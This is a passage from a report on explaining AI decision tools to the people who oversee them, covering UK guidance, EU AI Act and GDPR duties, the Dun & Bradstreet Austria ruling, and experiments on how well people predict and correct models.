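Either model can make a mistake, which complicates any explanation. Suppose a scan report shows no sign that the disease has spread to other organs, but the first model wrongly records that it has. The second model may then choose the right treatment for disease that has spread and cite the guideline correctly. An explanation of the second step alone would look correct. To catch the error, a doctor would have to compare the first model's summary with the scan report.

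The participants considered three kinds of explanation. A *written statement* describes in plain language how the system works and what information it uses. *Step-by-step reasoning* shows, like a flowchart, how the system got from one patient's records to a recommendation. *SHAP charts* show which words in a clinical report most affected the facts the system extracted.

Participants thought that current statements often included too little about how people would use the information, and they suggested that MHRA provide or endorse a template. They saw step-by-step reasoning as a useful starting point, although it takes time to read at first, and they wanted it to make gaps in the source data clear. Some worried that the records might omit things such as a patient's preferences or life at home. Participants had more basic doubts about the charts, because the factors a statistical method picks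 out may not match how doctors reason, and because SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which also need explaining.

Participants broadly agreed that different people need different explanations. Developers need enough detail to find and fix faults. Regulators need proof that the system is safe, and global explanations are more useful to them. Clinicians need to know whether a recommendation for a particular patient fits accepted medical practice, preferably from a short summary that they can expand when they have time. Patients mostly do not want technical detail, but they want to understand how a decision about their health came about, what the options are and what side effects to expect. Participants also warned against explaining too much, since an overloaded reader may become less confident. Some argued that a little knowledge can make users overconfident.

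One suggestion was to check whether clinicians find the explanations plausible from experience. That would catch some absurd outputs, but it would not test whether the explanations are faithful to how the tool produced its outputs.

The workshop was a discussion and did not compare how well clinicians understood OncoFlow with each of the three kinds of explanation. The MHRA does not present the findings as formal policy.

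MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives separate measurements of OncoFlow. The developers worked with 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health NHS Trust. The final version extracted clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy, and the best method for finding the relevant national and European guidelines was 92% accurate. The developers also planned to assess user comprehension, but the published results include no comprehension score. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important". Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. These preferences are useful for designing a screen, but they do not measure understanding.

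A comprehension score would not have been hard to get. Some breast tumours have high levels of HER2, a protein that certain drugs target. A specialist could read one patient's summary and predict which of OncoFlow's suggestions would disappear if the tumour were HER2-negative, and the developers could rerun the tool with that change to check the prediction.

In the same programme, 19 trainee GPs assessed SmartGuideline, a tool that answers medical questions from official guidelines, and 83% of them felt its answers had moderate or strong explainability. MHRA acknowledges that this did not establish how much explainability clinicians need before they trust a tool.

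OncoFlow also relies on large language models. *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), the government's guidance on responsible data and AI projects, warns that SHAP and LIME may be ineffective for such models or not apply to them. A team that started from the testing framework's short list of checks, where SHAP and LIME come first, could easily miss this. The ethics framework also advises teams to decide how much explainability they need before choosing a technique, so that they don't invest in a system that can't provide it.

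### Which checks produce a score

Some of these checks give results that another person could verify, while others give only an opinion or a declaration.

| Check | What the team ends up with | What a score would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution chart | a ranking of factors | how well the ranking matches reruns with those factors changed |
| Expert review | opinions on whether the explanation makes sense | how plausible experts find it |
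| Comprehension check | answers or comments from users | how well they understand it, if the questions have right answers |
| Changing the inputs | a result for each change | how often the modellers' expectations were right |
| Asking whether the explanation is reproducible | yes or no, with evidence | how often a rerun gives the same explanation |
| Asking whether users know enough | yes or no, with evidence | nothing, unless the evidence is itself a test |

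None of these checks has a pass mark or requires operators to predict the tool's output, so a department could follow all of this guidance and still launch a tool without knowing whether any caseworker can do so. An exercise in the testing framework could be used to check this with little change. For a rule that grants eligibility to people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000, testers should try someone who meets both conditions, someone who fails one, someone who fails both, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. They know from the rule that the last person is not eligible, and they check that the software gives the same result. If caseworkers also worked out the answers, the same cases would show whether they understood the rule.

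### Flexible guidance and fixed numbers

CDDO deliberately made the framework flexible, arguing that rule-based systems, predictive models and chatbots need different approaches and that not every project needs every test. It advises teams to test in proportion to the harm a tool could do, which is greater for a system that diagnoses illness than for an assistant that corrects typing errors. Departments also approve projects in different ways, so they can adapt the framework to their own procedures.

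Each team could set its own pass mark for understanding before running the test, just as the framework already has teams document their targets for accuracy and response time at the start of a project. A uniform pass mark would be hard to defend, because what counts as a good score depends on how often the tool flags claims. If a tool flags 5 claims in 100, a caseworker who always predicts "no flag" will be right 95% of the time without understanding the tool, whereas 80% might be a good score for a tool that flags half of all claims.

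CDDO has since proposed fixed thresholds for other qualities in *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for departments. It sorts AI services into four tiers of risk and puts benefits triage in the second highest. Services in that tier must be right in at least 92% of test cases, their accuracy may differ by no more than 5 percentage points between protected groups, and no more than 2% of test prompts may lead to unsupported claims. For transparency and explainability, they need an entry under the government's standard for publishing information about its algorithmic tools. Services in the highest tier also need a model card, a short document describing the model. A department could publish both documents even if none of its caseworkers could explain a flag.

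The numbers are there because, according to CDDO, the most common failure is that departments don't deploy AI at all, since nobody is sure what counts as good enough. Teams are presumably just as unsure about explanations. The reference model also has a four-point scale for the answers that teams give to assessors. "We have tested this" scores one. To score four, the team must say what the testing showed, what control is in place, who owns it and how they will revise it. On this scale, many of the yes-or-no answers about explainability would score badly unless the team had results to go with them.

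These numbers are not settled policy. The reference model describes its core commitments as mandatory, but the page that links to it, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, is labelled as an alpha version, not an official GOV.UK page, with content that may change.

The same site has two sets of questions for project teams. CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3*, which brings together the Home Office's approach, has 146 questions, nine of them on explainability and transparency. CDDO's *Service Assessment Questions* (2026) is for assessors of government digital services, who can ask a team with a novel or complex model how it is making sure users and the department will be able to explain the outputs. The team could answer with scores from an explanation test or with a description of its plans.

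The guidance is still changing. The team responsible for the ethics framework used feedback from over 100 people across government for the 2025 version and planned another version for the first half of 2026, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). In April 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that departments deploying AI "are expected to consider risks and impacts" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No public figures seem to exist on how many departments use the testing framework, and no department appears to have published results from an explanation test that followed it.

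## What European law requires operators to understand and explain

Most of the British guidance is advisory, but two European Union laws create binding duties. The AI Act of 2024 regulates how organisations build and use AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over how others use their personal data.

The AI Act's heaviest rules are for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several in public benefits, hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, and AI in those products can be high-risk too. A tool that helps decide benefit claims would usually come under Annex III, and a diagnostic tool under Annex I.

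The company that develops a system and markets it under its own name is the *provider*, and the agency or hospital that uses it is the *deployer*. An office that builds its own tool is both. The Act uses "operator" for organisations like these, not for the caseworker or doctor who checks the outputs. The deployer assigns "human oversight" to that person, whom this report calls the *overseer*.

### Duties to overseers and to the people affected

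Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also supply the system so that individual overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret outputs correctly, and remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

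The law requires that operators be "enabled" to understand a tool. The provider of the benefits office's points tool could meet much of this requirement by supplying the list of points, a warning about over-reliance and a button for overruling a flag. It would probably have complied even if a caseworker never read the list.

The duty on over-reliance is even weaker, because an operator can be aware of the tendency and still follow a wrong flag, especially with forty claims to clear by evening. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. The analysis also discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty of awareness.

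Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, in the wording reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Whether a deployer complies therefore depends on whom it assigns. A hospital that gave the job to a doctor who could not interpret the output would probably be in breach, however good the provider's manual was.

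Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must have based the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision must have had legal or similarly serious effects. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". An office might reply that its tool selected the claim for review and that a caseworker then found undeclared income. That reply arguably covers both points without explaining why the tool selected the claim. The right applies only to Annex III uses (except critical infrastructure), so it doesn't cover a patient whose doctor used a tool that is high-risk only as a medical device.

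### Which dates stand in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, because the standards, guidance and national authorities needed to support them were late. With the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the timetable is as follows:

| Provision | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy of staff | provider and deployer | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
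| Article 13, outputs that deployers can interpret | provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Article 14, human oversight | provider | as for Article 13 |
| Article 26, competent overseers | deployer | as for Article 13 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | deployer | 2 August 2026, though its practical effect is doubtful |

A tool launched before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so the provider can keep selling the same design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that launched a tool in December 2026 and left it unchanged could wait until then before Article 26 applied to its caseworkers.

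It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The postponement covers parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended Act. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same date before the amendment. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The exemption for existing tools also seems to cover the whole Act, including Article 86. If a claimant invoked Article 86 now, the deployer could reasonably argue that the article applies but the right does not yet cover any tool in use. A court may have to settle this.

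### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR's right to an explanation already applies. The leading case on it began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The customer, whom the courts call CK, went to the Austrian data protection authority. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had given her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about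 her "equal weighting".

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although the company had supplied nothing new. CK sued again. The information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month, so the explanation apparently did not describe the calculation that had counted against her.

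The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose. The list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether people with the same data had received different scores. If they had, the company's description of its method could not be complete.

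### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether the GDPR required all this. The judges replied in February 2025 that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. A company had to explain even a complex calculation, but neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself.

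The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest a decision that a machine made alone, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. Smith and Clifton had reasoned similarly about the budget letters in Idaho.

For credit scoring, the judges suggested that the national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose a much simpler scoring tool starts everyone at 40 points, adds 2 for each year at the current address up to a maximum of 20, adds 15 for anyone over 30, and accepts a score of 60 or more. An applicant aged 26 who moved in three years ago scores 46 and is refused. The company could tell her that ten years at the same address would have raised her score to 60, enough to be accepted, which would show her that the tool counts address history.

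She would not learn that being over 30 would also have been enough, with a score of 61. Both statements are true, so a company that preferred not to discuss age could give only the one about her address. The judges did not say how many changes an explanation must cover, but a company that left out age would struggle to meet their requirement that the person understand which of her data it had used.

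The word "actually" may matter more than the suggestion about changed data. The judges said that if the company's equal-weighting account did not match the assessment that led to the refusal, the company had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the real result. In an explanation test, a plausible account of a different calculation would therefore count as wrong.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

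Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that such a general exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Secrecy should not lead to a refusal of all information.

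This would have helped in Idaho, where recipients had to sue to learn that the claimed trade secret was a spreadsheet. But the process is still slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found for CK, and the Vienna court then had to apply the ruling.

An authority that receives the model could also check the company's explanation by running CK's data through the model with one fact changed, although the judgment does not require this.

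### Disclosure compared with the two tests

Telling CK how different data would have changed her result looks a lot like counterfactual simulation, except that the company supplies the new result, so nobody has to predict it. Software could generate the sentence about ten years at the same address, and an employee could send it without knowing that five years would give 50 points and another refusal. Nobody tests the applicant's understanding either, since a court reads the explanation and decides whether it is intelligible.

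The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas a caseworker or doctor normally makes or approves the decision. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a tool's output, unless another EU law already provides the right.

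The AI Act's rules on overseers are closer to the two tests because they concern the staff. A caseworker who can "correctly interpret" a flag should be able to pass an explanation test on it. Article 14 does not mention predicting flags, but being able to do so would help with one of the abilities it lists, because an overseer can hardly notice "unexpected performance" without some expectation of what the tool normally does.

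### Whether anyone must show that overseers understood

None of these articles requires a deployer to test its overseers or to keep a record of what they understood. Providers must draw up technical documentation showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, but this documentation is mainly evidence about the system's design. Deployers must choose competent people. A test score would be good evidence of competence, but a job title and a certificate of attendance might also be good evidence.

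The EU has relaxed its rule on general AI literacy. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and under the amended article they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller businesses. Article 26 still requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be competent, so deployers cannot rely on the softer rule for them.

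The most concrete official suggestion comes from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI. In a non-binding guide, it recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which works only in test environments and deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Before launch, the deployer gives these outputs to the people who will use the tool and analyses how they respond. In one example, a tool proposes an aid amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the error, mark it and enter the right amount. In another, a doctor has to catch an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. AESIA also recommends evaluating staff after training and using counterfactuals to help overseers interpret outputs.

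A forced-error test does measure over-reliance, and a department could easily copy it. The test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Suppose two officials each see 20 proposed amounts, 4 of them wrong, and both reject all 4. If the first also rejects 1 of the 16 correct amounts and the second rejects 12, they have caught the same number of errors, but the second did so mostly through general suspicion of the tool.

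Even a good score doesn't show that an official understands the tool. Someone who knows the aid rules can work out each family's amount and catch every planted error without knowing how the tool reaches its figures. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the tool tends to make mistakes on families with irregular earnings, planting a few absurd amounts for families on steady wages won't show whether officials would notice those mistakes.

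AESIA sets no pass mark or number of cases. Its guide lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare, including manuals that describe the forced-error mode, but none that record how the overseers performed. An authority that asked only for the listed documents would learn that a test was available, but not whether anyone had passed it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options for authorities, from simple checklists to far more resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The documents on AESIA's list are closer to checklists, and its forced-error exercise is a small experiment.

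More detailed rules are being prepared. A European standard on human oversight is in draft, and the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October 2026. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which are mostly providers in the Act's terms. The amended Act also tasks the Commission with issuing guidelines on how to apply Articles 13, 14 and 26, and these may be more useful to deployers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties in those articles to later guidelines.

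## An experiment with a visible and a hidden house-price model

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should be able both to understand a tool and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and three other Microsoft researchers, tested whether understanding a tool helps people notice its mistakes. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Those who saw a short formula predicted the model's outputs better than anyone else, but people who saw a formula were often worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

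### Four ways of presenting the same prices

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. For each apartment they saw eight facts: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school.

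The researchers gave some participants a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and gave others one that used all eight facts. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only the facts and the resulting price. The formula for the two-fact model was $350,000 for each bathroom, plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. For a two-bedroom apartment with one bathroom and 1,080 square feet, it gives $350,000 + $1,080,000 − $260,000 = $1,170,000. The researchers rounded this to the nearest $100,000, so participants saw $1.2 million. The apartment had sold for $1.25 million.

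The longer formula had the same values for bathrooms and floor area as the shorter one. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price. With one exception, every group therefore saw the same price for the same apartment, and only the presentation could explain differences between the groups. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

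The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the real selling price after each one. For each of twelve new apartments, participants with a model predicted the price the model would give, saw the model's price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The first step was a forward simulation test, and the last was a decision about the same case.

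### Better predictions, but equally good estimates

The table gives each group's average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment.

| What participants saw | Error in predicting the model's price | Distance of their estimate from the model's price | Error in their estimate of the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact model, visible formula | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
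| Eight-fact model, visible formula | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two-fact model, hidden formula | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight-fact model, hidden formula | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |

The visible formula made the model much easier to predict, but only when it was short. People who saw the long formula did worse than those who saw no formula. Even the best group fell far short of Lipton's standard of stepping through every calculation. With the formula on the screen, they could have calculated the model's price and been off by at most $50,000 because of rounding, so many of them were evidently guessing.

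The researchers had also expected people to follow the short visible model more closely than the long hidden one, but they found no significant difference. The model's error on these ten apartments averaged about $180,000, which is smaller than the error of any group. People without a model were off by $331,000. The model helped, but there was no human–AI synergy, because participants would have done better to copy its price every time.

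The way people were shown the model made little difference to the accuracy of their own price estimates. The largest gap in accuracy between groups with a model was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average selling price. The largest gap in predicting the model's output was $129,000.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were very similar. In the first experiment, people with the short visible formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the long hidden one, but this difference did not reappear in the second.

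The third experiment, with 1,000 new people, measured reliance differently. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*, or how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of about 0.67. The average was 0.64 for the short visible formula and 0.60 for the long hidden one, and the difference was again not significant. Another group saw the hidden model's prices labelled as a human expert's, and that group's average was 0.61.

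### One bedroom and three bathrooms

In the first three experiments, the researchers chose the last two apartments expecting the model to misprice them. They could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they looked for an apartment with too many and found one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The short formula priced it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. This was the exception mentioned above, since the longer formula gave about $1.1 million.

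The researchers made up the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million. There is no selling price to compare with, so calling that estimate a mistake depends on the researchers' judgement. Presumably, though, few buyers would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

In the first experiment, people with the short visible formula estimated this apartment's price at $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's estimate. The averages were $1.38 million with the long visible formula, $1.36 million with the short hidden one and $1.25 million with the long hidden one. Overall, people who saw a formula stayed significantly closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The second experiment had the same pattern.

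The results for the real apartment were less clear. Seeing a formula made no significant difference to how far people moved away from the model's price, but the people who saw one gave estimates further from the real selling price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one.

The group that best predicted the model's prices therefore corrected it least on the three-bathroom apartment. Predicting the model and correcting it require different knowledge. Anyone who knows that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can predict a very high price for an apartment with three, but to realise that the price is absurd, they need knowledge of apartments that the formula doesn't provide.

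People who could not see the formula apparently assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they predicted a lower price than it gave. They would have lost marks on a prediction test, even though they were right that the layout mattered. A tester who looked only at scores would have preferred the people who could see the short formula.

### Attention and anchoring

In the third experiment, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not. The researchers suggested two reasons why this differed from the earlier results. The first was *information overload*. People may overlook an odd layout when there are so many figures on the screen, but in the third experiment they had already considered every apartment before any formula appeared. The second was *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first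 two experiments, people gave their estimate while looking at their own prediction of the model's price, which was too high if they had correctly predicted an inflated price. In the third, they were looking at their own first estimate instead.

The fourth experiment, with 800 new people, used only the short formula and left out the prediction step, so people had no prediction to anchor on. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were as follows:

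| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Again, without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, so anchoring on a prediction cannot fully explain the effect. With the warning, both groups moved further from the model's price, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

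This is consistent with information overload but does not prove it, because the researchers did not measure what people looked at or ask them to explain their estimates. The formula may also have made the high price seem justified by showing where each $350,000 came from, and a warning about the layout would weaken that impression too. Overload alone also does not easily explain the first experiment. People with the long visible formula had the most figures to read, but they departed further from the model on the three-bathroom apartment than people with the short one. Anchoring could explain that result, because the people with the long formula had been worse at predicting the model's price.

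A benefits office could add a similar warning to unusual claims, but it would first need a way to find them. In the experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them for that reason. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. It would miss some, and if it flagged a third of all claims, caseworkers would probably stop reading the warnings. The researchers also suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it, and having people make their own judgement before they see the model.

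### How far this applies to trained staff

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50. They earned nothing extra for working through the formula or estimating a price accurately. A caseworker has professional reasons to be careful and may use the same tool for years. Long use would probably narrow the gap between visible and hidden formulas, since people can learn a tool's patterns from its outputs.

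House prices are a familiar subject, but few participants are likely to have known the Manhattan market well. A professional valuer would probably have noticed three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning. But explanations may change how experts think too. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had people from the real-estate industry estimate listing prices for German apartments on their own, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and explanations. They concluded in the working-paper version that explanations based on input factors can reshape how users make sense of information. This could help or mislead an expert, depending on whether the model is right.

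*Comparables XAI* (2026) gives some idea of how individuals use such explanations. Its participants, some with real-estate backgrounds, estimated values such as house prices with the help of similar examples. One noticed that the AI had priced all the comparable houses too low, so this participant raised the estimate, which can correct a consistent error. Another mainly checked whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then followed the system's price. That check would not have caught the bathroom problem, because an extra bathroom usually does make an apartment more expensive, and the mistake was in the size of the increase.

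Making a judgement before seeing the model may also protect experienced staff less than it protected these participants. In a small pilot for the third experiment, people estimated a price, saw the model's price and revised their estimate for each apartment in turn. Among those shown the short formula, first estimates moved closer to the model's prices, apparently because they had learned to value apartments as the model did. After a thousand claims, a caseworker's first judgement could likewise reflect many of the tool's tendencies.

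The model was also much simpler than many real tools. It was a weighted sum of at most eight facts, but the eight-fact version was still too much for most people to use. The experiments did not test short rule lists or written explanations, which might work differently.

The experiment had many participants but tested only one weakness in the model, because every unusual apartment had too many bathrooms. A visible formula might help people catch another kind of fault, such as a tool that counts a factor it should ignore. The researchers used the formula to find the bathroom problem, but they had time to study it and were looking for cases where it would fail, while the participants were trying to price the next apartment. A delivery team could use a formula in the same way before launch, then warn operators about the cases it gets wrong.

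### Later experiments on explanations and feedback

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026, but other experiments have tested parts of the result. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 Mechanical Turk workers which of two models would price New York Airbnb listings more accurately. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants saw charts of the factors each model used, and showing fewer factors did not make them better at choosing. This suggests that the advantage of a short formula may not extend to judging which model is better. It doesn't contradict the finding that a short formula is easier to predict, because participants did not have to predict the models' outputs.

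Participants who saw SHAP charts chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for those who saw charts with random numbers. The benefit of a real explanation was modest and varied between the two versions of the data, at about 9 percentage points with one and 3 with the other.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for bicycles with a transparent or a hidden model. Their average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.090), but the result is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so a small effect is still possible.

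All participants in the apartment experiments learned some real selling prices during practice, so the results could not show what that feedback contributed. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) compared explanations with feedback directly. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Some also saw a chart of the factors that mattered overall, and others saw a chart of the factors that mattered for that couple. Half of the groups learned after each couple whether there had been a second date. Participants could earn up to $5 extra for accuracy, so they had more reason to use the information than the people pricing apartments.

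Feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects, and only the effect of the overall chart in the first experiment was statistically significant. Neither chart made people's estimates significantly more accurate, although no participant reported difficulty understanding the AI system.

In the first experiment, feedback improved accuracy by about half as much as it increased reliance. In the second, it had no significant effect on accuracy. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback made people's reactions to the AI more extreme. For example, if someone started at 40% and the AI gave 60%, feedback made them more likely to go past the AI's estimate, say to 70%, or to move away from it, say to 30%. Going past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21% of responses, and moving away from it rose from 3% to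 7%. If following the AI had made someone's estimate worse, they tended to rely on it less when judging the next couple.

A single result is weak evidence about the quality of a probability forecast. If the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of wanting a second date and they don't want one, the forecast may still have been good, because about three in ten such couples should say no. Feedback on many cases at once might have shown participants how reliable the AI was without encouraging them to react to each disappointment, but the experiments did not test that.

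## Which explanations help people predict a classifier

The house-price formula was short enough to print on a screen. Many decision tools are too complex for that, so their makers explain individual outputs instead. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict a *classifier*, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "flag" and "no flag". Most made no measurable difference. The experiment is still worth copying because its design rules out several ways of scoring well without understanding the model.

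### Two classifiers and five kinds of explanation

One classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used facts about a person, such as education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were neural networks and were right a little over 80% of the time.

Five methods were used to explain why the model judged the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. *LIME* listed the five words that counted most, weighted them and added up the weights. "Funny" and "moment" counted towards a positive output and "sucks" against it. *Anchor* gave a rule that as long as certain words are present, the output will very probably stay the same whatever happens to the others. *Decision Boundary* changed the sentence one step at a time until the output flipped, and showed how the model's leaning shifted at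 each step. *Prototype* showed the most similar known example, another lukewarm review with a "but" in the middle, and the words that made the two similar. It needed its own version of the classifier, one that compares new cases with stored ones. *Composite* combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took the tests in person, and a screening test checked that they understood the procedure and their type of explanation. Ten returned for another test with different data and a different type of explanation. After exclusions, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests with 2,166 responses.

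### Learn, predict, see explanations, predict again

The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 cases, each with the correct answer and the model's output.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the correct answer, the model's output and an edited version of the case, and they predicted the output for the edited version. They then predicted it again with an explanation of the original output. The result was the change in accuracy between the two rounds. The edited film review read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model still judged it positive. Three of six responses were correct before participants saw a LIME or Prototype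 explanation, and five of six were correct afterwards.

The forward test uses different cases for explanation and testing because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME's total, for example, practically states the output, so people can "predict" the output by reading the total. A high score on a test that reuses the explained cases may therefore only show that people can read the explanation. Three earlier studies had reused cases this way, and the practice continues. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output for a text while looking at the explanation of that output.

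Participants averaged about 63% on the reviews and 71% on the incomes from examples alone. These scores are the baseline, so a score of 71% on the incomes after seeing explanations would have meant that the explanations hadn't helped.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on the other half. Suppose a benefits tool decides 80 claims in 100 correctly. A caseworker who ignores the tool and works out the right decision will predict 80% of its outputs on an ordinary sample of claims, but only 50% on a balanced sample, which is no better than chance. But a balanced score doesn't show how often someone would predict the tool correctly in everyday work, where its errors are rarer.

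Participants had to make a prediction for every case, even when their explanation didn't seem to apply. Otherwise, a rule that fits only one case in ten could have scored highly because people could have skipped the other nine.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the 16 examples twice and answered the same questions twice. A group that repeated everything without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

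### Two clear effects out of twenty

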